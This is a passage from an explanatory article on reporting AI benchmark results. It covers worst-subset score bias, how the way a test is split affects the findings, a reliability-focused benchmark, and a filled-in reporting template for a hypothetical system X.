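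A worst-subset score is usually too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores, just as the highest is usually too high. If a system's true score is 80% in each of eight domains with 50 questions apiece, its lowest observed score will average about 72%. With 1,000 questions per domain, it will average about 78%. Domingues and colleagues limited this problem by dropping any kind of misbehaviour with fewer than 100 usable questions.

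The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the test. On Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Splitting the questions into text and pictures would reveal this, but splitting them by another trait might hide it by spreading the picture questions evenly across the groups.

A leaderboard can't determine what level of accuracy is required. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) sets it at 100%. It orders tests by difficulty, from single additions to high-school mathematics, and judges a model by the hardest test it passes without a mistake. The tests must be free of errors, because one wrong answer in the key would fail a perfect model. Even a model that gets 300 out of 300 questions right could have a true error rate of about 1%.

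### A template for reporting

A short report can keep the claims apart. This one is filled in for system X, with a required level of 80%:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Three systems, 4,000 questions, one attempt each |
| Subsets | Four subjects with 1,000 questions each, chosen before scoring |
| Overall lead | 6.3 points over Y, standard error 0.7 |
| Order across subjects | X first in four of four. Mean τ 0.56, against 0.97 for random splits |
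| Size of lead by subject | 4 to 8 points over Y, 4 to 14 over Z |
| Worst subject | Map reading, 38%, standard error 1.5. Below the required 80% |
| Repeated attempts and rewording | Not tested |
| Intended uses not covered | Any other subject, and any language but English |
| Conclusion | X is the best of the three in all four subjects and is not good enough for map reading |

The low τ comes entirely from Y and Z, which swap places between subjects, so it casts no doubt on X's lead.

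Official guidance supports two of the template's entries. NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy is a reason to state which one a standard error describes. In the template, it describes generalized accuracy, but only within these four subjects. ISO 24029 defines robustness in terms of a system's level of performance, so the template gives the worst subject's score as well as its rank.

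The report should include the entry for repeated attempts even when it is marked "not tested". Without it, the leading models on Humanity's First Exam would look almost perfect. The entry is easy to leave out because most leaderboards have no data for it.
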